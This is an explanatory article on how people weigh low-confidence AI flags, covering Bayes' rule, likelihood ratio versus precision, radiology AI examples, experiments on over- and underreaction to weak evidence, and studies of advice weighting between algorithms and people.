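# Why Weak AI Signals Can Get Outsized Weight in Human Judgment, and How to Present Low-Confidence Warnings

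## What is a weak AI signal, and how much should it change a belief?

Banks, hospitals and accounts departments use AI systems to search large numbers of cases for the few that may need a second look. The output is often a flag, a message that there may be a problem such as fraud, disease or an error, usually without a stated probability. A person then decides what to think and what to do. Many of the conditions these systems look for are rare, and most flags for a rare condition tend to be false, even if the system is good.

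Probability theory provides a standard for how much weight people should give such signals. To see how much weight people do give them, psychologists and economists run experiments on how people revise their beliefs, and engineers have observed for decades how pilots and plant operators respond to alarms. These studies find that people give some weak signals too much weight and others too little, and learn to ignore many. The results are hard to interpret partly because "weak" can mean two quite different things.

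### An assistant that flags invoices

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 100 are fraudulent. An AI assistant reads all of them and flags 80 of the fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is how common the condition is before anyone sees a flag, here 1%. The assistant catches 80% of the frauds, which is its sensitivity or hit rate. It wrongly flags 5% of the honest invoices, which is its false-alarm rate. (Medical papers usually give the complement, 95%, and call it specificity.)

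Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 80 out of 575, or about 14%. The remaining 86% is the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the flag is as evidence. It is the rate at which the flag appears when the condition is present divided by the rate when it is absent. Here, that is 80% divided by 5%, or 16.

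The 80% is the probability of a flag given fraud, and the 14% is the probability of fraud given a flag. The two are easy to confuse, and a clerk holding a flagged invoice needs the 14%. Statisticians' use of "likelihood" for the first kind of probability adds to the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* entry calls the term "an unfortunate, but now unavoidable, choice of terminology".

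### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects the two. In its usual form, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence equals the prior probability of the hypothesis, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Write that out once for "this invoice is fraudulent" and once for "this invoice is honest", then divide the first line by the second. The overall probability of the evidence appears in both lines and cancels, which leaves something much simpler:

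**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 16 gives 16 to 99, which is a probability of 16 out of 115, or 13.9%. This matches the count in the table.

The rule also applies when the assistant doesn't flag an invoice. The assistant leaves 20% of frauds and 95% of honest invoices unflagged, a ratio of about 0.21, so the clerk should lower the estimated chance of fraud from 1% to about 0.2%.

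A second assistant flags 60% of fraudulent invoices and 50% of honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1.2. Of its 5,010 flags, 60 are correct. A clerk who sees one should raise the estimated chance of fraud from 1% to 1.2%, a change too small to matter for nearly every purpose.

Log odds make the gap between the two assistants easier to see, because pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* page recommends them for this reason, as a way to get a grip on "strength of evidence". A flag from the first assistant adds four doublings to the odds, while a flag from the second adds about a quarter of one. Matching one flag from the first assistant would take about fifteen flags of the second kind on the same invoice, and those flags would have to be independent. If fifteen detectors all react to the same odd letterhead, their combined flags are little stronger as evidence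 than a single flag.

The same caution applies to what the clerk already knows. The ratio of 16 is right for someone who knows only that the invoice came from this pile. A clerk who has noticed that the supplier's bank details changed last week should start with an estimate well above 1%. But if the assistant flagged the invoice because of that change, the flag adds almost nothing to what she already knew, and multiplying by 16 would count the same clue twice.

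### Two senses of "weak"

From here on, weak evidence means a signal with a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a low-precision flag is one that is wrong more often than right. The first assistant's flags are low-precision but strong evidence. At a base rate of 1%, a flag is right more often than wrong only if its likelihood ratio is above 99. An assistant that catches 80 frauds can reach that ratio only by flagging fewer than 80 of the 9,900 honest invoices, so a false-alarm rate of 5% is about six times too high.

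Flags can also be right often and still carry little information. If half the invoices in a pile were fraudulent, the second assistant's flags would be right 55% of the time but barely worth reading. In a pile that was 90% fraudulent, random flags would have a precision of 90% and carry no information.

In philosophy of science, *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle, 2023) makes the same distinction. It separates overall support for a hypothesis, which is its probability given all the evidence, from incremental support, which is how much a piece of evidence raises that probability. Precision describes overall support when all you know about the case is the base rate and the flag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* lists the likelihood ratio as a measure of incremental support.

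People can misjudge each property separately, and in opposite directions. Someone who hears that 86% of an assistant's flags are false may dismiss the assistant, even though its flag multiplies the odds by 16. Someone else may see a red banner from the second assistant and start to suspect a supplier on almost no evidence.

Operators can learn only one of the two properties from experience on the job. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that operators can estimate fairly well how often an alarm is right, but not its underlying hit rate and false-alarm rate. A clerk who checks flagged invoices sees that most are honest and a few are fraudulent. To work out a likelihood ratio, she would also need to know how many of the 9,425 unflagged invoices were fraudulent.

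### The same distinction in radiology

Hospitals test AI tools on real scans, so radiology has data on how accurate their flags are. *Predicting the Value of Radiology Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Larson, Poff and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 AI models from one vendor. According to the abstract on Stanford University's *David Larson* page, a large national radiology practice assessed the models and its own radiologists on 88,645 examinations before deployment. Across the tasks, the radiologists generally had higher precision and the AI higher sensitivity.

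*Pertinent Insights on Evaluating the Value of AI Models in Radiology* (Hall, 2026) gives the dissection model's sensitivity as 85.4%, its specificity as 98.9% and its precision as 21.1%, with a dissection prevalence of 0.3%. In 100,000 scans, that sensitivity, specificity and prevalence imply 300 dissections, 256 correct flags and 1,097 false ones, for a precision of about 19% rather than 21.1%. Rounding could explain the gap, because a prevalence of 0.345% also rounds to 0.3% and would give a precision of about 21%.

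Either way, about four in five flags are false. But the likelihood ratio is 85.4 divided by 1.1, or roughly 78, so a flag raises the patient's chance of having a dissection from 3 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5. The flag is very strong evidence of a dissection, even though the patient still probably doesn't have one. Larson told Hall that people may not yet realize how much prevalence matters.

*Worthwhile or Not?*, a study at a university hospital, tested a tool that looks for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on routine brain MRI scans. It reports a precision of 21.0% if every possible aneurysm counts as correct, and 5.1% if only definite aneurysms do. By the broader count, the tool's flags are right as often as the dissection flags. But the tool flagged 226 of 854 scans, more than a quarter, when at most 7.7% had an aneurysm. Even if it caught every aneurysm, it must have flagged about a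 fifth of the healthy scans, so its likelihood ratio cannot be higher than about 5.

The opposite case comes from stroke care. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* describes a tool that looks for a blocked artery in the brain. In one group of patients, 80 of its 87 flags were correct, a precision of 92%. But 105 of the 159 patients in that group (66%) had a blockage, and the tool's likelihood ratio is just under 6.

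A fourth tool looks for clots in the lungs of cancer patients on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* reviews a study of more than 3,000 patients in which the tool raised 104 alerts, 36 of them correct, and missed one clot.

| Tool | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection | 0.3% | about 78 | 21.1% |
| Lung clots in cancer patients | 1.3% | about 43 | 34.6% |
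| Blocked brain artery | 66% | about 6 | 92.0% |
| Brain aneurysm, generous count | 7.7% | at most about 5 | 21.0% |

The likelihood ratios here are calculated from the published counts and rates. The stroke tool has much higher precision than the dissection tool, but its flags are much weaker evidence. If blocked arteries were as rare as dissections, fewer than 2% of the stroke tool's flags would be correct.

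Precision also changes when a tool moves from one setting to another. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, treat sensitivity and specificity as properties of the test and precision as a property of the test in a given population. They add that studies for regulatory approval commonly use a prevalence of about 50%, mainly to keep the sample small. At that prevalence, the first invoice assistant would have a precision of 94%, compared with 14% on ordinary invoices, even though its hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases.

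Less extreme versions of this occur in practice. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of AI that detects bleeding in the brain, reports precision between 49.6% and 60.8% among unselected emergency patients, and higher precision in groups where about a third have a bleed. When its developers tested the stroke tool on a broader group of 226 patients, it kept its sensitivity and specificity, but its precision fell. Sensitivity and specificity may also change at a new hospital, which may have different scanners and milder cases, so Klontzas and colleagues want hospitals to test tools on their own patients.

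### Believing and acting

An invoice flagged by the first assistant is probably honest, but it can still be worth checking. Suppose a check costs 20 dollars and a missed fraud costs 1,000. If checking always uncovers a fraud and prevents the loss, it pays whenever the probability of fraud is above 2%, since 2% of 1,000 dollars is 20 dollars. At about 14%, the expected loss from letting the invoice through is about 139 dollars, so the clerk should check it, even though she should expect to find nothing wrong.

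The 2% threshold depends on the costs. If a check uncovers only half of all frauds, the threshold doubles to 4%. If the check also holds up a payment and annoys a good supplier, it costs more than 20 dollars and the threshold rises again.

With these numbers, neither an unflagged invoice nor a random one is worth checking, because 1% is below the 2% threshold. A flag changes the decision only if it raises the odds from 1:99 to more than 1:49, which requires a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. The second assistant's flags have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so they should never lead to a check.

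If the company checks nothing, it loses 100,000 dollars to fraud. If it checks the first assistant's 575 flags, it spends 11,500 dollars and loses 20,000 to the frauds that the assistant missed, for a total of 31,500. This saves more than two thirds of the original loss, even though about six out of seven flags are wrong. If the company checks all 5,010 flags from the second assistant, it spends 100,200 dollars and still loses 40,000 to fraud. The total is 140,200 dollars, which is more than it would lose without the assistant.

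A designer who knows these costs will therefore deliberately build a detector with low precision. Most detectors compute a score and raise a flag when it passes a cut-off that somebody has chosen. If an invoice is worth checking when its chance of being fraudulent is above 2%, it makes sense to flag every invoice above that level, including many that are 97% likely to be honest.

Manzey and colleagues describe how a fully rational operator would respond if an alarm were the only information available. The operator would respond to every alarm if the alarm's precision were above a threshold set by the harms and benefits of each choice, and to none if it were below. If other data are available, the operator can also verify the alarm before deciding whether to act on it. Checking an invoice is an example of verification, which often takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even when the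 probability of a problem is quite low.

Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to belief. A clerk who checks every flagged invoice may think each one is fraudulent, or she may think each is probably fine but check because missing a fraud would be expensive. Finding out whether she gives the flags too much weight requires asking her for a probability, or knowing the costs of checking and of missing a fraud well enough to infer one from her behaviour.

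### What a stated confidence means

Some systems attach a number to the flag, for example "fraud, 94% confidence". The clerk can treat that number as the probability of fraud only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 94% of the cases to which it assigns 94% turn out to be fraudulent. One common check is the Brier score, which Klontzas and colleagues describe as the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. They also note that hospitals still make little use of methods for expressing uncertainty in imaging.

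A stated confidence can differ from precision for several reasons. The simplest is that the number may never have been a probability. Many models produce a score between 0 and 1 that ranks cases well but doesn't match how often the predicted outcome occurs. A language model can also write "90% sure" or "possibly" in its answer, but nothing guarantees that those words match how often it is right. To check, one can collect a few hundred such statements and count how many were right.

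A confidence figure that is accurate for one population can also be wrong for another. Suppose developers train and calibrate the first assistant on a collection in which half the invoices are fraudulent, and it reports one confidence figure for all its flags. With prior odds of 1 to 1 and a likelihood ratio of 16, that figure would be 94%, which is accurate for that collection. Among the company's own invoices, the right figure is 14%. Someone who knows both base rates can easily correct the figure by converting 94% back into odds of 16 to 1, dividing by the old prior odds to recover the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the new prior odds.

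A well-calibrated confidence rating for a single flag can differ from the system's precision, which is an average over all its flags. The assistant's 575 flags might include 50 that it rates at 90% and 525 that it rates at just under 7%. Both ratings could be accurate, with 45 frauds in the first group and 35 in the second, and overall precision would still be 14%. A clerk who sees only the flag can't tell which group a case belongs to, and so should put the chance of fraud at 14% every time. If the clerk also sees a trustworthy confidence rating, that rating should replace the 14%.

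### What counts as overweighting

People overweight a signal when they change a belief more than the signal's likelihood ratio warrants, and underweight it when they change the belief less. To measure this, an experimenter can divide a person's odds after the signal by their odds before it. This gives the likelihood ratio the person in effect used, which the experimenter can compare with the true one.

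A clerk who knows that 1% of invoices are fraudulent sees a flag on one and now puts its chance of fraud at 5%. Her odds have gone from 1:99 to 1:19, so she has multiplied them by about 5. She has underweighted the flag if it came from the assistant with a ratio of 16, but badly overweighted it if it came from the assistant with a ratio of 1.2.

The starting point, or base rate, matters just as much, since misusing it can also make the final belief wrong. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of the experimental literature, counts any departure from correct probabilistic reasoning as a bias. It distinguishes underinference, which is drawing too little from a signal, from base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to how common the condition was to begin with.

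One person can commit both errors at once. Imagine a clerk who treats the 1% base rate as if it were 10%, and the first assistant's flag as if its likelihood ratio were 8 when it is 16. Her odds come to 8 to 9, so she puts the probability of fraud at 47%, more than three times the correct figure. Her estimate is too high only because she overestimated the base rate. She gave the flag too little weight, though someone who saw only her estimate might think she had trusted the machine too much. When experimenters report that people overreact to weak evidence, they are making a claim about how people treat a likelihood ratio near 1, and a belief that is too high isn't enough to establish it.

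## Do people overreact to weak evidence in general?

For a long time, experiments suggested that people do not overreact to weak evidence. In the standard test, an experimenter fills one bag mostly with red chips and another mostly with blue ones, picks a bag at random, draws a chip from it and asks how likely it is that the chip came from the mostly red bag. Benjamin reviewed such studies and concluded that people usually adjust their estimates too little, and that this underinference is "by far the dominant direction of bias".

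But earlier experiments had mostly left out the weakest signals. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, note that in every reviewed study where people saw a single chip from a symmetrical pair of bags, the chip pointed to the right bag at least 60% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or more. When the three economists tested ratios closer to 1, the bias reversed.

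### Knowing the direction but not the distance

Their explanation is that people often know which way news points but not how much it should change their beliefs. A good poll raises a candidate's chances, and praise from a boss raises the chance of a promotion, but few people could say by how much. Someone who couldn't judge the strength of news at all would treat all of it as moderately strong, and so would overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

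Most people have some idea, and the model describes what they do with it:

1. The person sees correctly which way the signal points.
2. She has an expectation of how strong such signals usually are.
3. She makes a rough estimate of how strong this one is. Her estimates are right on average, but any one of them may be off.
4. Because she knows the estimate is rough, she settles on a value somewhere between it and her starting expectation.

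The strength of a signal, S, is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. A ratio of 1 has a strength of 0, and a ratio of 9 has a strength of 2.2. If true strengths and people's errors both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the four steps lead on average to

**perceived strength = k × S^β**

The exponent β is the variance of the true strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors, all on the log scale. With no errors, β is 1 and the person tracks the true strength exactly. As the errors grow, β falls toward 0 and she moves closer to treating every signal alike. The multiplier k depends mostly on the strength she expected at the start. Whenever β is below 1, she overreacts to signals weaker than some crossover point and underreacts to stronger ones. Augenblick and colleagues also prove that there is a single crossover under much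 looser assumptions, which don't require bell curves or people who weigh their estimates optimally.

In their first experiment, they estimated k at 0.88 and β at 0.76. Suppose the computer picks one of two decks at random, a green one with 55% spades or a purple one with 45%, and shows you a spade from it. The likelihood ratio is 55 divided by 45, or 1.22, which is a strength of 0.20. The formula turns this into a perceived strength of 0.26, or a ratio of 1.30. The correct probability of the green deck is 55%, and the formula predicts you will say 56.5%.

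If the green deck is 90% spades and the purple deck 10%, the ratio is 9 and the strength is 2.20. The formula turns that strength into 1.60, or a ratio of about 5. The correct answer is 90%, but the formula predicts that people will say 83%.

| How often the card points to the right deck | True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct belief | Predicted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
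| 55% | 1.22 | 1.30 | 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 1.78 | 1.78 | 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 90% | 83% |

These predictions come from putting the estimated k and β into the formula. The overreaction to weak evidence is large as a proportion but small in percentage points. In the top row, people treat the card as more than twice as strong as it is, but their belief ends up only about half a point too high, because even a signal twice as strong would barely move it. By comparison, underreacting to the 90% card leaves their belief seven points too low.

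### Cards and basketball

The first experiment, in March 2021, had 500 participants from the online platform Prolific. Each played 12 rounds with one card per round, and the researchers varied the decks so that the card was right from 50.5% to 95.3% of the time. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to calculate. Five participants, chosen at random, received a bonus of $10 or $100, and accurate answers improved their odds of getting $100.

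Nearly all participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction. On average, they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as they were. They clearly overreacted to cards that were right 50 to 60% of the time and clearly underreacted to cards that were right at least two thirds of the time, with no consistent bias in between. The fitted point where overreaction gives way to underreaction is 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

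To check whether people simply dislike answering "50%" after seeing a card, the researchers included some rounds in which both decks had the same mix, so the card carried no information. In those rounds, 96% of participants said exactly 50%.

A follow-up in March 2024, with another 500 people and 15 rounds each, set the chance of the green deck before the draw at a half, a third or a quarter. The pattern held, with β at 0.61 and the crossover at 68%.

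The third experiment used a setting more familiar to its participants than card decks. In April 2024, Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 American basketball fans a series of game situations, told them a team's chance of winning, and asked for a new estimate each time someone made or missed a shot. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about who will win, while the same basket in the fourth is much stronger evidence. Compared with an online calculator built on past games, the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times as much weight as they should have and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds as much. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came around the third quarter. Here β was only 0.41, so the fans were less sensitive to differences in strength than the card players were. The researchers suggest this is because a basketball game is more complex.

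The model also implies that people with noisier estimates should show a larger bias. In the card experiments, the bias was larger in people who gave more erratic answers or scored lower on a short test of reflective thinking, and it was larger in earlier rounds. It also seemed larger in people who reported more uncertainty about their answers, though that estimate is less precise.

### Betting and options markets

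Augenblick and colleagues then looked at prices on a betting exchange to see whether the pattern holds when people have real money at stake. The price of a bet on a team implies a probability that the team will win. Nobody knows what the right probability was at each moment, so the researchers needed a test that doesn't require knowing it.

Their test compares a belief's movement with the fall in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time. Uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Say a belief starts at 50% and news takes it to either 80% or 20%. The squared change is 0.3², or 0.09, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also 0.09. A belief that goes from 50% to 53% and back has a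 movement of 0.0018 but no fall in uncertainty. If beliefs reverse like this too often, people are reacting to noise.

The sports data cover more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 events in five sports between 2006 and 2014. In all five, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty early in the game, when news is weak, and dropped below it later. In ice hockey, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty again at the very end. Options on the S&P 500 stock index from 1996 to 2018 showed the same pattern. Far from an option's expiry date, the implied probabilities kept shifting although the news resolved almost no uncertainty. Movement dropped below the fall in uncertainty about ten trading days before expiry.

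The market evidence supports the model less strongly than the experiments do. The researchers couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time remaining as a proxy. Excess movement also has other possible causes, including base-rate neglect, and a market price isn't any one person's belief. Still, the market data show that the pattern isn't limited to people answering artificial questions online for small payments.

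### Four assumptions

Augenblick and colleagues describe what happens when each of their model's four assumptions fails. First, people must pay attention to the signal, and they may ignore one that is weak enough. Second, they must know which way it points. If they don't, they hedge toward their old belief and generally underreact. Third, their estimates of its strength must be reasonable, since a systematic error could outweigh the effect. Fourth, they must be at least partly aware that these estimates are rough, because otherwise they have no reason to shrink them.

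The first assumption matters most outside the laboratory. In the card and basketball experiments, participants saw one signal at a time and had to answer a question about it. Someone with forty messages on a screen and no obligation to respond may give the weakest ones no weight. The experiments measure how much people change their judgments after they notice a signal, but not how often they notice one.

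### Strength and weight

Psychologists had found part of this pattern decades earlier. Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how reliable it is. They argued that people attend to strength and neglect weight. (Their "strength" is narrower than the S in the formula above, which covers everything that makes a signal informative.)

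For example, suppose a coin favours either heads or tails, by 60 to 40, and you want to know which. Five heads in five flips and eleven heads in seventeen are equally good evidence that it favours heads, because both have five more heads than tails, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. But five out of five looks far more striking.

Augenblick and colleagues replicated one part of this finding, that people react less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. The shortfall was about the same for weak and strong evidence, so it seems to be a separate bias on top of the shrinkage.

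### When the pattern breaks

Almost all of these experiments ask people to choose between two possibilities. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, varied the number from 2 to 11. Participants showed the usual underreaction with two possibilities, but with three, most overreacted at every signal strength tested. The overreaction grew with the number of possibilities.

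They explain this by attention. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be any of five kinds, which have a 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% chance of rising in price. If its price rises, the chance that it is the best kind should go up from 20% to only 28%, because the middle kinds also rise often. But the rise makes people think of the best kind, so they give it too much weight and neglect the others. With only a good and a bad kind, there is less to neglect, and people's usual caution about the signal has the larger effect.

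So the 64% crossover applies only to a particular kind of question, and not to a doctor weighing six possible diagnoses.

A second complication is that a signal's strength often depends on several factors. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, show that the usual pattern appears when people neglect one of these factors. When people neglect more than one, the pattern can break down, and they may overreact to both weak and strong signals.

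In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, which appears to be an earlier presentation of the same project, Bastianello and Imas (2025) asked people to judge from a firm's monthly profits whether the firm was good or bad. How informative a month is depends on the size of the surprise in profits, ε, and their persistence, ρ, which is how much of one month's result carries over into the next. In their set-up, the strength of the signal is (1 − ρ)ε + (1 − ρ)²/2, so high persistence makes any one month less informative. They estimated that participants ignored differences in persistence and acted as if it were always 0.6.

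For a firm with a persistence of 0.9, a small surprise of 0.2 has a true strength of 0.025, and a large surprise of 2 has a true strength of 0.205. Someone who assumes a persistence of 0.6 but reads the surprises correctly perceives strengths of 0.16 and 0.88. She overestimates both, and the stronger signal by more. Bastianello and Imas drew people's attention to persistence by asking extra questions and having them describe examples from their own experience. People then responded more to persistence but less to the size of the surprise. Attention seems to be limited enough that pointing out one neglected feature takes some of it away from another.

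### Supporting evidence that lowers belief

Weak evidence can also move people's judgments in the wrong direction. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) described a "weak evidence effect", in which people who receive a weak piece of supporting evidence judge an outcome to be less likely than people who receive none. For example, hearing that a town has bought ten extra recycling bins might make someone more doubtful that it will meet its recycling target. The researchers attribute the effect to people focusing on the one weak cause they were given and forgetting the other ways the outcome could come about.

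Such a reaction can also be justified. A reference letter that praises only a candidate's punctuality is mildly favourable in itself, but it also suggests that the writer had nothing better to report, so a reader may reasonably lower her opinion of the candidate.

Base-rate neglect provides a different route to the same result. The classic demonstration is by Kahneman and Tversky (1973), who gave people short descriptions of men and asked whether each was an engineer or a lawyer. They told some participants that 70% of the men were engineers and others that 30% were, and the two groups gave nearly the same answers. In a common way of writing the bias down, people multiply the logarithm of the prior odds by a number α that is smaller than 1:

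**log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + signal strength**

This pulls every starting belief toward 50%. Its effect on the final belief depends on whether the person started above or below 50%. The table assumes a weak supporting signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and a person who reads its strength correctly but has an α of 0.8.

| Belief before the signal | Correct belief after it | Belief with base-rate neglect |
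|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 87.4% |

In the top row, the belief nearly triples even though the person has judged the signal perfectly. In the bottom row, supporting evidence has lowered the belief. With a starting belief of 90% and an α of 0.8, any supporting signal with a likelihood ratio below about 1.55 has this effect. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) point out that base-rate neglect can make an already confident person less confident after weak confirmation.

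How often this happens is less certain. Ba and colleagues found nearly three times as many moves in the wrong direction after signals that confirmed what people already had reason to expect as after signals that went against it, which fits this explanation of the weak evidence effect. But in the card and basketball experiments, Augenblick and colleagues estimated α at 0.94 to 0.98, much closer to 1 than in the table. They also found base-rate neglect only with strong signals, whereas the explanation requires it with weak ones. Their card experiments did not use starting probabilities below a quarter, though, so they can't show how people treat a base rate of 1%.

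### Two signals that should add up

Suppose 1% of newborns have a genetic trait. Of those who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are independent given whether the child has the trait. If a child tests positive on both, how likely is the child to have the trait?

The answer is 98%. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) asked students in New York and East Anglia a version of this question, with "a very small proportion" in place of the 1%. Of 93 students, 3% gave an answer high enough to be right. About 20% averaged the two figures and answered 45%. Another 14% multiplied them and answered 14%, and 14% gave the higher figure, 70%. The students who averaged or multiplied answered below 70%, so in their answers the second positive test lowered the chance of the trait. In two other versions,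 with different percentages or a different story, only 1% were right.

Odds show why the answer is so high. Before any test, the odds of having the trait are 1 to 99. A positive result on test A alone raises the probability to 70%, so its likelihood ratio is 231. A positive result on test B alone raises it to 20%, so its ratio is about 25. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives odds of about 58 to 1.

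Piccione and Rubinstein call such signals weak, but signals with such high likelihood ratios are strong evidence. Two signals with ratios of 1.2 combine to a ratio of 1.44, which is still very weak evidence. The students mistakenly treated a percentage that already includes the base rate as a measure of the test's strength. People can easily make the same mistake with flags for rare problems. If two independent detectors are each as accurate as the first invoice assistant, whose flags are right 14% of the time, an invoice that both flag has a 72% chance of being fraudulent.

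The students weren't paid for correct answers, and most spent about two minutes or less on the question. But Piccione and Rubinstein report that many colleagues who knew probability theory were also surprised.

### What decides the direction

These results conflict less than they seem, because the experiments tested people under different conditions. The card players knew the direction of a single signal, had only two possibilities to consider, and started with the probability of each near 50%. Under those conditions, the likelihood ratio determines whether people overreact, and they do when it is below about 1.8. This is the best supported of the findings, based on three experiments of 500 people each.

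A starting belief far from 50% can matter more than the signal. The formula from the first card experiment implies that people treat a likelihood ratio of 1.2 as 1.27. At a base rate of 1%, that overreaction would raise the final belief only from 1.2% to about 1.3%. If someone sees one weak warning of a rare problem and concludes that the problem is 10% likely, misjudging the signal as the card players did can't be the main reason. They more likely ignored how rare the problem is, or fixed on the one explanation that the warning brought to mind.

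The form in which people receive signals becomes important when there are several. The card players saw how often each suit appeared in each deck, and those are the frequencies a likelihood ratio compares. Piccione and Rubinstein's students instead saw how often each test was right.

People also differ greatly in how they respond to evidence. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) tested many updating biases in a single laboratory experiment and found all of them, in combinations that varied from person to person. Optimism and pessimism were among the main drivers, along with mistaken ideas about runs of luck. The card experiments show the same spread on a smaller scale. At any given strength, some participants overreacted to a card while others underreacted to the same one. An average close to the correct answer can therefore hide many people who are far too high or far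 too low.

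## Do people give a machine's advice more weight than a person's?

The cards and test results in those experiments had no reputation, but a flag comes from a machine, and people have opinions about machines before they see one work. Too much trust in machines could lead people to give even a weak flag a lot of weight, and distrust might lead them to nearly ignore a strong one.

When a question has a right answer, people often give the same advice more weight if they think it came from an algorithm than from a person. But they tend to turn against the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and they often prefer a person's advice on matters that seem personal. Psychologists have mostly studied this by comparing the two sources, which doesn't show whether people gave either one the right amount of weight.

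### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard method has three steps:

1. A participant, whom psychologists call the judge, makes an estimate.
2. She sees an estimate from an advisor.
3. She makes a final estimate, often with a bonus for accuracy.

The weight of advice is how far she moved, as a fraction of the distance she could have moved:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

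Suppose a clerk puts the chance that an invoice is fraudulent at 10%, an assistant puts it at 60%, and she settles on 25%. She has moved 15 points out of a possible 50, so her weight of advice is 0.30. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the assistant and 1 if she adopted its figure.

The measure can give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the clerk starts at 58%, hears 60% and ends at 64%, her weight is 3. Researchers therefore often limit the values to between 0 and 1. The measure also requires numerical advice, so it doesn't apply directly to a flag that gives no probability.

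The right weight depends on how accurate the two parties are. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

**best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)**

A judge and an advisor who are equally accurate should each get half the weight. An advisor whose typical error is half the judge's has a quarter of the variance and should get 0.8 of the weight, while one whose typical error is three times the judge's should get 0.1.

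People usually stay too close to their own first estimate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people in earlier research usually moved 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found a shift of 39%. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. People moved an average of 48% of the way toward the advice when the advisor was described in a way that sounded good, and 32% when the description sounded poor.

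### The same advice with a different label

Logg and colleagues tested whether the word "algorithm" alone changes how much weight people give advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some were told it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people.

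The next two experiments were closer to matters of taste. In one, people predicted where songs would rank on that week's Billboard chart. In the other, they read a description of a man or woman and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find a possible date. In both, people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice.

| Task | Participants | Weight on algorithm | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|---|
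| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, repeated | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Another visual estimate | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The first three rows are the fairest comparison because both labels described a group's combined judgment. In the last two rows, the human advisor was a single person. Someone could reasonably trust one stranger less than a calculation, particularly in the last row, where participants knew the algorithm drew on 314 people.

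Researchers in the field did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues showed 119 of them the materials from the dating experiment and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give advice from people 14 points more weight than advice from the algorithm. Participants had given the algorithm's advice about 12 points more.

People preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgment. In another experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, before making any estimate of their own. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but people had more confidence in themselves than in another participant.

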